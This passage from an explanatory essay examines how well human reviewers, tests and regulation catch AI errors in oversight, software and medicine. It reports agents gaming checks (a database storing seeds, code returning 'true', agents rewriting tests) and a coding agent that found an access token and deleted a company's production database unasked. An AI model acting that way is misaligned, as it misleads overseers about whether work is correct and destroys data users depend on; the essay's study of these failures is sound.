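All of these doctors were still doing colonoscopies, with or without AI. Someone who only approves an agent's finished work gets much less practice and could lose skill faster, but the colonoscopy studies don't test that.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's case

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the loss of skill is part of a general pattern they call "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can follow, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. Users grow tired of the requests and pay less attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice and become worse at noticing when something is wrong. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success, further training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful reading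 even less likely. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the core of the problem as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing system as that system does more of the work.

Experiments give good support to the claim that people often fail to catch AI errors. The evidence that overseeing AI makes people steadily worse at it is much weaker. It consists of self-reports, a study of brain activity during essay writing, and findings like the Polish one, which later studies did not reproduce. But a reviewer who misses most errors from the start is a problem even without any decline.

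Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions already under way. The difference is real, but the Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that some professionals can work with AI for a long time and keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that people rarely read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that a better interface alone can't fully overcome the fatigue of approving requests for hours.

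Many proposed remedies aim to make each approval more careful or to reduce the number of approvals. Reviewers can record their own view before seeing the agent's, and the software can prompt them at important moments to say what evidence would change their mind. Automated checks can handle whatever needs no judgement, and the agent can present a complete piece of work instead of asking for approval at every step. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop output targets that penalise careful reading. They can also make sure that the approver doesn't benefit from approval.

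The most useful proposal here may be to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This directly estimates the chance that the reviewer catches an error, even when nobody knows the full correct answer. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but with so few errors the true figure could plausibly lie between about 36% and 81%. The employer has to remove any planted errors the reviewer misses before anyone uses the work. The method tests only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, so it could miss the bizarre mistakes that may distinguish AI from people.

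Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better. They note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals, so it is largely unknown how much they would help people who oversee agents.

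### What useful review requires

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these experiments tested reviewers under poor conditions. Review might work much better if reviewers had independent information and enough time, and formed their own opinion first.

The evidence is best for independent information. One example is the reading experiment that Chandna and colleagues repeated, at least for an AI judge. Sánchez suggests that something similar may explain why AI helps doctors with some tasks and not with others. When an AI marks a spot on a colonoscopy video, the doctor can look at the spot. In a trial with 685 patients, this help raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. When an AI proposes a diagnosis for a complicated case, checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4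 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who could tell when the model was right should have gained far more than two points. Neither trial tested this explanation, so Sánchez treats it as a hypothesis.

An explanation written by the AI is not independent information. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate, which makes human approval less likely to replace a missing check. A task often has no check because there is nothing to compare the answer with, and in that case the approver has nothing to compare it with either. The main exception is a reviewer who knows something relevant that nobody has written down, such as a manager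 who knows that two colleagues can't work together.

There is less evidence on whether giving reviewers more time helps. Huang and colleagues cite research in which checking weakened under time pressure and mental load, and the judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had only three to ten minutes per answer. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Neither experiment compared short reviews with long ones. Reviewers need enough time to read the work, but more time may not help much if they have nothing to check it against.

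The evidence on whether people should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's is mixed. People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before reaching their own, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording a view in advance. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried both orders with 70 clinicians. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only their usual resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders is small, and an average over all cases doesn't show how clinicians did when the AI was wrong, which is when forming their own opinion first should matter most.

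The trial also showed that the AI can anchor on the clinician's diagnoses, even when told to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases reported in The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. To get two independent opinions, an organisation would have to keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both were complete.

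A reviewer who meets all of these conditions has more or less done the task. Suppose reading a scan takes ten minutes and comparing the result with the AI's report takes two. A radiologist who reads the scan first spends twelve minutes, which is longer than doing the work without AI. The second opinion can be worth the extra time when an error would be very harmful. A quicker compromise is for the radiologist to read a random tenth of the scans before seeing the AI's reports, which takes just over a minute per scan when averaged across all scans. This would show how often the radiologist and the AI disagree, but it wouldn't catch errors in the other nine-tenths.

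### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to override, reverse or disregard its outputs.

These duties do not apply yet. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, amendments published in July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

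The requirements are strongest on the overseer's power to stop or override a system, which can prevent harm once the overseer has found an error. They are weaker on finding errors. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that the overseer must catch. Staying alert to automation bias is probably not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when it was wrong. If regulators accept a trained person with a working override as effective oversight, an organisation could comply while its overseer misses most of the errors. If they want evidence that the overseer catches errors, organisations could provide it by testing the overseer with planted ones.

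## Software: what tests catch and what they miss

Programmers have more ways to check their work than people in almost any other field, and for decades they have planted errors in code to find out how good those checks are. Besides the compiler, they have automated tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests usually finish within minutes and can be repeated at any time. A colleague may then read the change.

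A team can introduce new code gradually. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sequence. The team runs the new version on recorded traffic, then on a copy of live traffic while users still get the old version's answers. Next it releases the new version to a small group of users, and finally to everyone in stages. If errors rise at any point, the team rolls back to the old version.

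Staged release is best at finding errors that are frequent and visible. Suppose the first small group makes 50,000 requests. If a fault crashes one request in 10,000, the team has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one crash, but the chance falls to about 5% if it crashes one in a million. A fault that adds a penny to every bill might not set off any alarm. Rolling back restores the old code, but it doesn't unsend emails or recover data that the faulty version overwrote.

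### The test oracle problem

A test needs a source of right answers, which testers call an *oracle*. For a function that adds up a shopping basket, anyone with a calculator can work out the right answer. But if a program predicts how high a river will rise, nobody may know the right output beforehand, because the program was written to find it. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable", along with programs whose output someone could check only with an impractical amount of work. By the time Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed the research in 2015, this lack of ground truth in software testing was known as the *oracle problem*.

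Testers can partly make up for not knowing the right answer, and *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) mentions three ways to do it. They can compare two programs that do the same job, although, as *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out, the conclusion is only as reliable as the program used for comparison. They can state conditions that any right answer must meet, such as a sorted list containing the same items as the unsorted one. They can also use metamorphic relations, which connect the answers to related questions. For example, closing a road can't make the shortest route between two towns shorter, even if nobody knows how long that route is. These methods can expose some errors but miss others. A route planner that always answered "40 km" would pass the road-closing test.

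Another common substitute is the program's current behaviour. A *regression test* records what the code does now and fails if a later change alters that behaviour. This works well if the current behaviour is right. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, examined what happens when it is wrong. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some other test could detect. A language model then wrote regression tests from the faulty code, without seeing the correct version.

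Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody fixed it. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the fault-revealing tests so they could count them. Existing tools would do worse, because they usually discard any test that fails on the current code, including those that reveal a fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83–91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault.

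Planted faults may differ from real mistakes, and faults chosen because existing tests had missed them would be hard for any test-writer to catch. But the result fits the earlier finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that tests written after faulty code catch fewer of its faults. It also adds a new harm, because a programmer who later corrects the fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction was the mistake.

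AI-written tests can also be too loose or too strict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that 38 reported tests too weak to detect the faults they should, and 11 reported tests that rejected correct behaviour. According to the review, these counts may not match how often each problem occurs.

### A database that stopped storing data

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells, from a conference talk, the computer scientist Ion Stoica's example of an agent that passed its tests but failed at the job. The example involves a key-value store, a simple database in which a program saves a value under a name, called a key, and later retrieves it.

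In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, including Stoica (2026), had agents build key-value stores from scratch, each for a particular workload. The team chose these stores partly because they are so easy to check. A read either returns exactly the bytes last written or it doesn't. After about twelve rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster, and it passed the correctness checks. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answered reads.

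The test data came from a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small starting number, or seed. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. The gain seems to have come from using less memory. One of the paper's example specifications has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values would take up 25 GB, so most would have to sit on a slower disk, but the seeds would take up only 4 GB. The store would have been useless for real customers' data, which nobody can recompute from a seed.

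The reviewer noticed because the gain was implausibly large. If the same trick had made the store 10% faster, perhaps nobody would have looked.

Krentsel and colleagues use this case to separate several ways in which a program can pass its checks and still fail in use:

| | What differs | Example | What can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement gap** | What people want and what they wrote down | Nobody wrote that the store must keep whatever values it is given | Judgement by people entitled to say what they want |
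| **Model gap** | The conditions assumed in testing and those in real use | The test values were predictable, and customers' values aren't | Realistic tests and evidence from use |
| **Evaluation gap** | What the specification requires and what the tests check | A written rule that no test exercises | More tests, or a computer-checked proof |

("Model" here means a model of the environment, not an AI model.)

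The key-value store may not have had much of a requirement gap. Liu and colleagues' example specification already requires a read to return the last value written, and a store can do that for arbitrary values only by keeping them in some form. On that reading, the requirement was fine and the test data was the main problem. Unpredictable values, one of the fixes the team recommends, would have exposed the trick at once.

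The same project had a clearer requirement gap. The specification gave a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent built a store that used all of it before handling any requests. The store ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The person who wrote the budget had assumed that any sensible design would leave some room. After the team added a line about headroom, the agent left about 15% free. The test run revealed this gap almost immediately, so a requirement gap doesn't always lead to an unchecked error.

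In a third case, the same code could be a cheat or a good design. An agent noticed that the keys in its test data were closely packed whole numbers, so it used each key directly as a position in memory. This was fast, but with most other kinds of key the store would have silently returned wrong results. Liu and colleagues say the right response depends on the intended use. If real keys will also be closely packed numbers, the team should write that into the specification and keep the design. Otherwise, the team should scramble the keys in the test. Somebody has to decide what the store is for, because more testing can't settle that.

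Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. People often discover what they want only when they see a program do something else. For example, a company may realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds only after an agent has paid out a four-figure one. And no description of the real world, however detailed, can establish that it leaves out nothing important. The exceptions are small, closed problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a team can check them all, but doing so doesn't measure how much power the circuit uses.

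One response is to have people approve the specification before agents start work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves the requirement gap to human approval and the model gap to evidence from the running system. Approval probably wouldn't have helped with the key-value store, though. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't written that a store must store things, and that few people would think to. An approver would have had to notice that this seemingly obvious requirement was missing.

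### Rebuilding old games

Some software projects have hardly any requirement gap. Video games reach players as machine code, and hobbyists try to recover source code that people can read and change. This used to take volunteer teams years, but the news site 404 Media reported that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it. In the strictest projects, the rebuilt source has to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game. An agent can try thousands of versions overnight, and a simple comparison shows whether each part matches.

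The original game supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write down what the game should do. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about speeding up an existing program, which already contains many earlier decisions about unusual cases. But if the new version isn't meant to be identical byte for byte, the comparison covers only what somebody runs. If no test stores a 4 MB value, for example, nobody knows whether the two versions treat one the same way. A faithful copy also reproduces the original's bugs, and matching bytes don't show whether a person could understand the recovered code.

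Most programmers fall somewhere between these hobbyists and Stoica's team. They have to preserve an existing program while adding a new feature that they can't check against an earlier version.

### What the people in charge of a project would accept

Estimates of how much tests miss in ordinary programming depend partly on who is asked. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide which proposed changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real problems reported to open-source projects and marks a change as correct if it passes the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

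The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of these changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Bad style may not count as an error, since the program does what the user asked. But it makes the next change slower and riskier, and by then people may not connect the difficulty with the earlier change.

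Failing the tests was good evidence that a change was wrong, but passing them was a much less reliable sign that it was right. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and METR thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers' verdicts are also a noisy measure of quality, since these experienced reviewers approved only 68% of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

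### What developers hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic engineers said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, but they were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the figure is dated. It is also vague, because some may have understood "fully delegate" as needing no verification, and others as needing only a light check. Many called the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target".

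Their preference for easily checked work is more likely to have lasted, though some problems are easy to miss. A security engineer described one proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem. Such a proposal might pass all its tests, so catching the problem would depend on whether someone with enough experience reads it.

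The engineers also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done, including small repairs and nice-to-have dashboards. The simple rule compares an agent with a person doing the same task, but for this work the alternative was often that nobody did it. An unchecked dashboard may still be better than none if people treat its numbers with caution, but it could be worse if they base decisions on it.

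In Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, possibly because the code broke less often or because people used Claude Code for more kinds of work.

Knowledge of the subject mattered more than whether people programmed for a living. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached it 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.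 In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, the accountant narrows the requirement gap, which a better programmer without that knowledge couldn't do.

However, "verified" here means only that a model read the session, judged it a success and found at least one concrete sign of this, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval. The store that didn't store data also had passing tests. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards or whether it worked. The analysis is good evidence of what people delegate, but much weaker evidence of whether they were right to delegate it.

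### An error everyone noticed

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it encountered mismatched credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, during which rental firms couldn't see their bookings or customer records.

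Everyone noticed this error almost immediately, without needing a test. But the database was gone before anyone could act, so this was an unchecked error in the sense used here.

Railway, the hosting company, gives its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control over everything in the account. It then sent a deletion command through Railway's programming interface, which carried it out instantly. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. With that delay in place, PocketOS's immediate discovery of the error would have been a sufficient external check.

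According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself, because one command could wipe both the live data and the backups on the same volume. Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Railway recovered the data within about two days, so the deletion was reversible, but PocketOS still lost that time.

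The agent also wrote a list of the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without the user's approval. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what caused its behaviour, but the list suggests that the agent had been given this rule and that the rule didn't stop it. Lorica advises removing an agent's credentials or blocking its access rather than relying on telling it to be careful.

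This is a problem for any rule that sorts tasks by whether someone will check them, because the task PocketOS delegated was routine and the damage came from a step outside it. Reserving database deletion for people would have protected PocketOS only if the agent had been unable to delete the database.

### Teams that forbid human review

Some companies have done the opposite of the simple rule. At StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who has access to what, a team of three barred people from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the agents at first wrote code to pass narrow tests, sometimes by simply returning "true". They could also rewrite the tests to suit the code.

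The team therefore replaced many of its tests with *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user is trying to do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the code, where the coding agents can't see or change them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of observed attempts that would probably satisfy the user. The team also had agents build working imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive. These let it run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

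The strongest argument for this practice is that it puts effort where checks work. Someone reading hundreds of agent-written changes a day would probably miss a lot, as the experiments on human approval suggest. Hidden scenarios aren't subject to fatigue, and they test what the program does instead of how the code looks. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares them in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but very effective. He was impressed, but remarked that security software was the last thing one would expect people to build this way.

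If 1,000 independent attempts at a scenario all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But that figure applies only to the scenarios someone included, and only if the imitations behave like the real services. The key-value store would have passed a million hidden tests that used the same predictable values. According to Willison, StrongDM's agents built the imitations largely from public documentation. Where the documentation is wrong, the imitations may be wrong in the same way. The judge is also a language model and may miss the same errors as the coding agents. McCarthy gives no defect rates and no comparison with reviewed code, so it is hard to tell how well the approach works.

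Cost limits who can copy the practice. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer, and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. So some of the money apparently saved on people reading code is spent on machines testing it.

StrongDM says that people under this system still decide what the software should do, which scenarios it has to handle and which constraints matter. These are mostly decisions about the requirement gap, and they resemble the planning decisions that Claude Code users tend to keep. The team has reserved fewer tasks for humans than most teams have, but humans still define what counts as success.

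Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the arrangement makes responsibility hard to trace. If the software gives the wrong person access to a customer's files, no person will have read the code at fault or built the imitation that failed to expose the error. The customer will still need someone at StrongDM to find the cause and answer for the harm. This is true even though StrongDM could fairly reply that careless reviewers, who approve changes without reading them, don't check the code either.

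## Medicine: who would notice a wrong recommendation

Programmers can roll back a faulty release, but doctors can't take back a drug the patient has already taken, so medicine relies more on a series of people and tests, any of which might stop a mistake before it does harm. *Clinical decision support* is software that helps clinicians decide how to care for a patient. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists alerts, reminders, treatment guidelines, summaries of patient records and diagnostic suggestions as examples. Some of these tools use AI, and others just look things up in a table.

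### One wrong recommendation

Suppose software recommends the usual dose of digoxin for an elderly woman with an irregular heartbeat. Her kidneys are weak and clear the drug slowly, so she needs less of it. But the blood test that shows her kidney problem is in another hospital's records, and the software never received it.

The clinician could notice the wrong recommendation if the woman mentions her kidneys or if the screen shows that a kidney result is missing. If the software defaults to normal kidney function without showing this, the clinician has little reason to check.

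The pharmacist sees the drug, the dose and probably the patient's other medicines. That is enough to catch a dangerous combination or a dose that would be too high for anyone. But this patient's dose would be right for most people, so the prescription looks fine.

A laboratory could find weak kidneys or too much digoxin in her blood, but it tests only for what someone orders.

The woman herself may feel sick or notice a yellow tinge to her vision. This would catch the error in time if she reported it and someone connected it with the drug, but she could easily blame a stomach bug.

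Finally, she may arrive in an emergency department with a dangerously slow heartbeat. By then the error has already harmed her, and the clinician who prescribed the drug may never find out unless the hospital contacts them.

The clinician, pharmacist, laboratory and patient could each catch such an error, but here one missing blood test makes the first three less likely to do so. Suppose their chances of catching it are normally 50%, 20%, 40% and 30%. If the checks were independent, only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 17% of errors would get past all four. If the missing test lowers the first three chances to 10%, 0% and 10%, 57% of errors get through.

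The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the software fails to suggest a blood thinner that the woman needs to lower her risk of a stroke. A pharmacist then has no prescription to question, and the woman has no side effect to report. The first sign might be a stroke, and even that wouldn't prove the mistake, because some people who take blood thinners have strokes too.

### The US rule

US law already treats software differently depending on whether a clinician can check it. Software that counts as a medical device falls under FDA, which can require evidence about the software itself, in some cases before anyone may sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of this category. To escape device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

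1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic laboratory equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
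4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

Two of FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion works. One program, which FDA does not consider a device, ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, explains the ranking and shows which studies best match the patient, so a clinician with enough time and training can judge whether the ranking makes sense. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. FDA considers it a device, although its rankings might be just as good.

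The FDA also recommends that software flag missing or unexpected data for the clinician. This could have helped the woman on digoxin, because a line reading "no kidney result available" would have given the clinician a reason to order the test.

The US rule and the simple rule differ when the clinician can't check the software's recommendation. The simple rule would then reserve the task for a person. Under the US rule, a hospital may still use the software, but FDA can ask its maker to show that it works. That evidence covers the software's performance across many patients, so it gives some idea of how common mistakes are but won't reveal a mistake about a particular patient. The simple rule doesn't require any estimate of how often people make mistakes.

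FDA revised its reading of the criteria in January 2026, including how they apply to software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA considers that software issuing a specific directive fails the third criterion, because it does more than support the clinician's judgement. But FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the change as a relaxation of the 2022 version.

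It makes sense for software to give a single recommendation when only one option is appropriate. But someone has to determine that, and if the software gets it wrong, it leaves out the option the clinician most needs to see. A list at least prompts the clinician to compare options.

The other change is that FDA now treats urgent decisions under the fourth criterion instead of the third, on the grounds that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble may therefore escape regulation, while one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours is a device, as is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged,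 and the agency still hasn't defined "time critical". The new reasoning is clearer, though, because a clinician's review offers little protection when there is no time to do it.

The trial with physicians in Pakistan suggests that having time isn't enough either. FDA discusses automation bias, including the failure to act when software gives no prompt, and notes that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information their software provides. But it doesn't ask for evidence that clinicians catch a given share of errors, so a program with excellent explanations could meet the fourth criterion even if hardly anyone reads them.

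### What would reveal the mistake

Medical tasks differ in what could expose an error and how soon:

| Task | What could reveal an error | When | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Another drug reference or the pharmacist | Usually before the patient takes the drug | An interaction missing from every reference |
| Scan marked normal | Symptoms or a later scan | Months or years later | A tumour that nobody connects with the earlier scan |
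| AI-written visit note | The clinician's memory or a recording | Minutes later, if someone looks | Something the note leaves out |
| AI-written chart summary | The full chart | Whenever someone reads it | Something the summary leaves out |
| Treatment choice | Trials on other patients | Often years later | The result this patient would have had with another treatment |

Drug-interaction alerts are the easiest to check, since a pharmacist can look up the same two drugs. But that check adds little if the hospital and the pharmacy buy their interaction data from the same supplier. Clinicians also learn to click past an alert that fires too often. The FDA does not regulate these alerts as devices if they rely on current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources and meet its other criteria.

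Visit notes are a more difficult case. AI tools can listen to a conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note for the medical record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists this among the benefits available now, "when done well". The clinician was in the room, so they can check the draft against their own memory of the visit. They will probably spot an invented operation but are less likely to notice that the note omits a passing remark about chest pain, particularly if they read it at the end of the day after twenty other visits.

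The number of corrections clinicians make is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Suppose 20 of 100 draft notes contain a medical error. The clinician fixes 12 of them and rewords another 30 notes for style. The software's log shows 42 edited notes and 58 unedited ones, but doesn't identify the 8 that still contain an error. If the share of edited notes falls over time, the drafts may have improved, or the clinician may have stopped reading them. To find out, the hospital could compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, if it keeps the recordings and has the patients' consent.

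A summary of a patient's chart is harder to check than a visit note, because the clinician often hasn't seen the underlying records. Checking for omissions means reading the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. FDA nevertheless includes patient summaries among the functions that can be exempt from device regulation. This is reasonable for a summary that links each statement to its source, since a clinician can quickly check what it contains, though the links don't help the clinician find what it omits.

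Errors in notes and summaries can also weaken later checks. If a note omits the patient's kidney disease, the next clinician, the pharmacist and any decision-support software may all work from that incomplete record and reach the same wrong conclusion, even if none of them makes a new mistake.

A clinician may never find out that a treatment choice was wrong. Suppose one drug helps 60% of patients with a condition and another helps 50%, and a clinician always prescribes the second. Half of the patients get better, and nothing in the results shows that the first drug would have helped more of them. A randomised trial could reveal the ten-point difference, but not which individuals would have benefited from the first drug. For some conditions, such as depression, a patient can switch drugs if one fails, so the clinician learns a little more, but an operation may rule out trying the alternative.

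A second clinician or an AI can check whether a treatment choice fits the guidelines and the trial evidence, but neither can confirm that it was the best choice for the patient. People have no obvious advantage over AI in applying the evidence, but patients do in deciding what they want from treatment, such as whether a few more months of life are worth severe side effects.

### Cancers between screenings

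Usually nobody re-examines a scan marked normal, so under the simple rule a person should read scans. Breast-cancer screening is an unusually good test of that rule because health services can eventually count many of the missed cancers.

They do so using *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Most are found when a woman notices a symptom. The tumour may have been invisible or not yet there when she had the scan, so an interval cancer isn't always a reader's mistake. But if one way of reading scans misses more visible tumours than another, it should be followed by more interval cancers among similar women. This check comes too late for the woman whose tumour was missed, but it can help a health service decide how to read other women's scans.

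Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains. The raw counts appear in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*:

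| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338 / 420 = 80.5% | 262 / 355 = 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections came without noticeably more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial mainly aimed to test whether AI-supported reading was at least acceptably close to standard reading on this measure, and it was.

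The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it would have appeared without any reduction in interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431 = 78.4%. The two groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may account for some of these. Others were probably cancers that would have surfaced only after the two years, and finding those early may have helped. But some may never have caused any trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The interval cancers are better evidence about harmful misses, but there were too few of them to be conclusive.

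Researchers had to wait to count the interval cancers. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, but at that point nobody could tell how many cancers screening had missed in either group. The researchers also needed a large number of women. A clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers over the following two years. If its readers got worse and the number rose by a quarter, to 22, the clinic couldn't distinguish the increase from ordinary variation.

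Follow-up can also show that an apparent false alarm was correct. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) applied an AI system to 249,402 past screenings in southern Denmark, each originally read by two radiologists. With its threshold set to match the first radiologist's sensitivity, the AI flagged 1,292 cancers and the first radiologists flagged 1,291, but some of the cancers were different. Of roughly 557 interval cancers, the AI flagged 126 and the first radiologists only 39. Without the two years of follow-up, those 126 flags would have looked like false alarms.

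The radiologists did better on cancers found at screening, flagging 1,252 to the AI's 1,166. Neither comparison is quite fair on its own, because the radiologists' readings helped determine which cancers counted as found at screening and which as interval cancers. The totals are more informative, and the limited overlap suggests that an AI and a radiologist can catch some of each other's misses.

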